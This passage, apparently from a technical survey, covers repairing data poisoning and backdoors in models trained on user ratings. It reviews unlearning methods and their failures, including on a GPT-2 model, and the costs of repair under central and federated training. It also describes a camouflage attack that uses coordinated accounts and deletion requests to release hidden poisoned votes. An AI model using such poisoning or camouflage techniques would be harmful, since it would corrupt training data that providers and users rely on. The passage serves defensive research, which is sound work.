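Some methods try to remove the effect of all the poison when the provider has found only part of it. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the parameters that matter most to the identified examples. Goel and colleagues found that it removed a simple backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, though it also made the model less accurate overall. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original method failed completely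 when Goel and colleagues swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which is closer to reversing preferences than a backdoor is.

Attackers can also exploit a provider's promise to delete users' data. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes attacks that add camouflage data to hide the poison's effect until the provider removes the camouflage. With ratings, one group of accounts could vote for B while a second group cancels those votes by voting for A. If the second group then asks for its data to be deleted, the votes for B take effect. A provider should therefore test the model again after any large deletion, including those users request.

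### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen examples without full retraining. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods against several attacks on an image classifier and on a GPT-2 model trained to judge film reviews. Even when given every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing time used for the original training, no method matched full retraining across the attacks.

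The results depended heavily on the type of attack. When poison had lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, continuing to train on the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But this typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. Some other methods lowered the image classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they support with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples do, so a short repair can't bring them all the way back. They also move the parameters in a direction that clean examples hardly affect.

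The usual check on unlearning tests whether the model still responds to the deleted examples as if it had been trained on them, and it can miss poison that remains. Most of the methods appeared to work by that measure, but a more sensitive test still found traces of the poison.

*DUP* (2025) combines a detector for poisoned examples with unlearning through LoRA adapters, and reports better results than earlier defences against several backdoor attacks on language models. Like most of the evidence on unlearning, these results concern backdoors rather than false preferences, so a provider should keep its original ratings and the means to retrain.

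### What repair costs in each system

| Task | Ratings held centrally | Ratings held on devices |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a mistake to ratings | Search stored ratings | Ask devices to search, and trust their answers |
| Restore an old version | Load it on the server | Load it and send it to every device |
| Retrain without one account | Use the provider's own computers | Repeat the rounds on users' devices |

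The biggest difference between central and federated training is in retraining. A provider that holds the data centrally can retrain at any time. A federated provider might have to repeat hundreds of rounds, and some of the original devices and their ratings will no longer be available. It can reduce the work by saving the shared model after every round. If a malicious client first joined in round 300 of 500, training can resume from the model saved after round 299, which leaves 201 rounds to repeat.

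Storing each client's updates is also feasible. The LoRA adapter that Tao and colleagues used has 3.41 million parameters, or about 14 megabytes at four bytes each, so 500 rounds with 100 clients would take about 680 gigabytes. But subtracting one client's updates afterwards doesn't produce a clean model, because honest clients computed their later updates from a model that already contained the poison. With secure aggregation, the server can't store individual updates. The operator may know which clients took part in a bad round, but not which caused the damage, so they would have to exclude all of them or return to an earlier version of the model.
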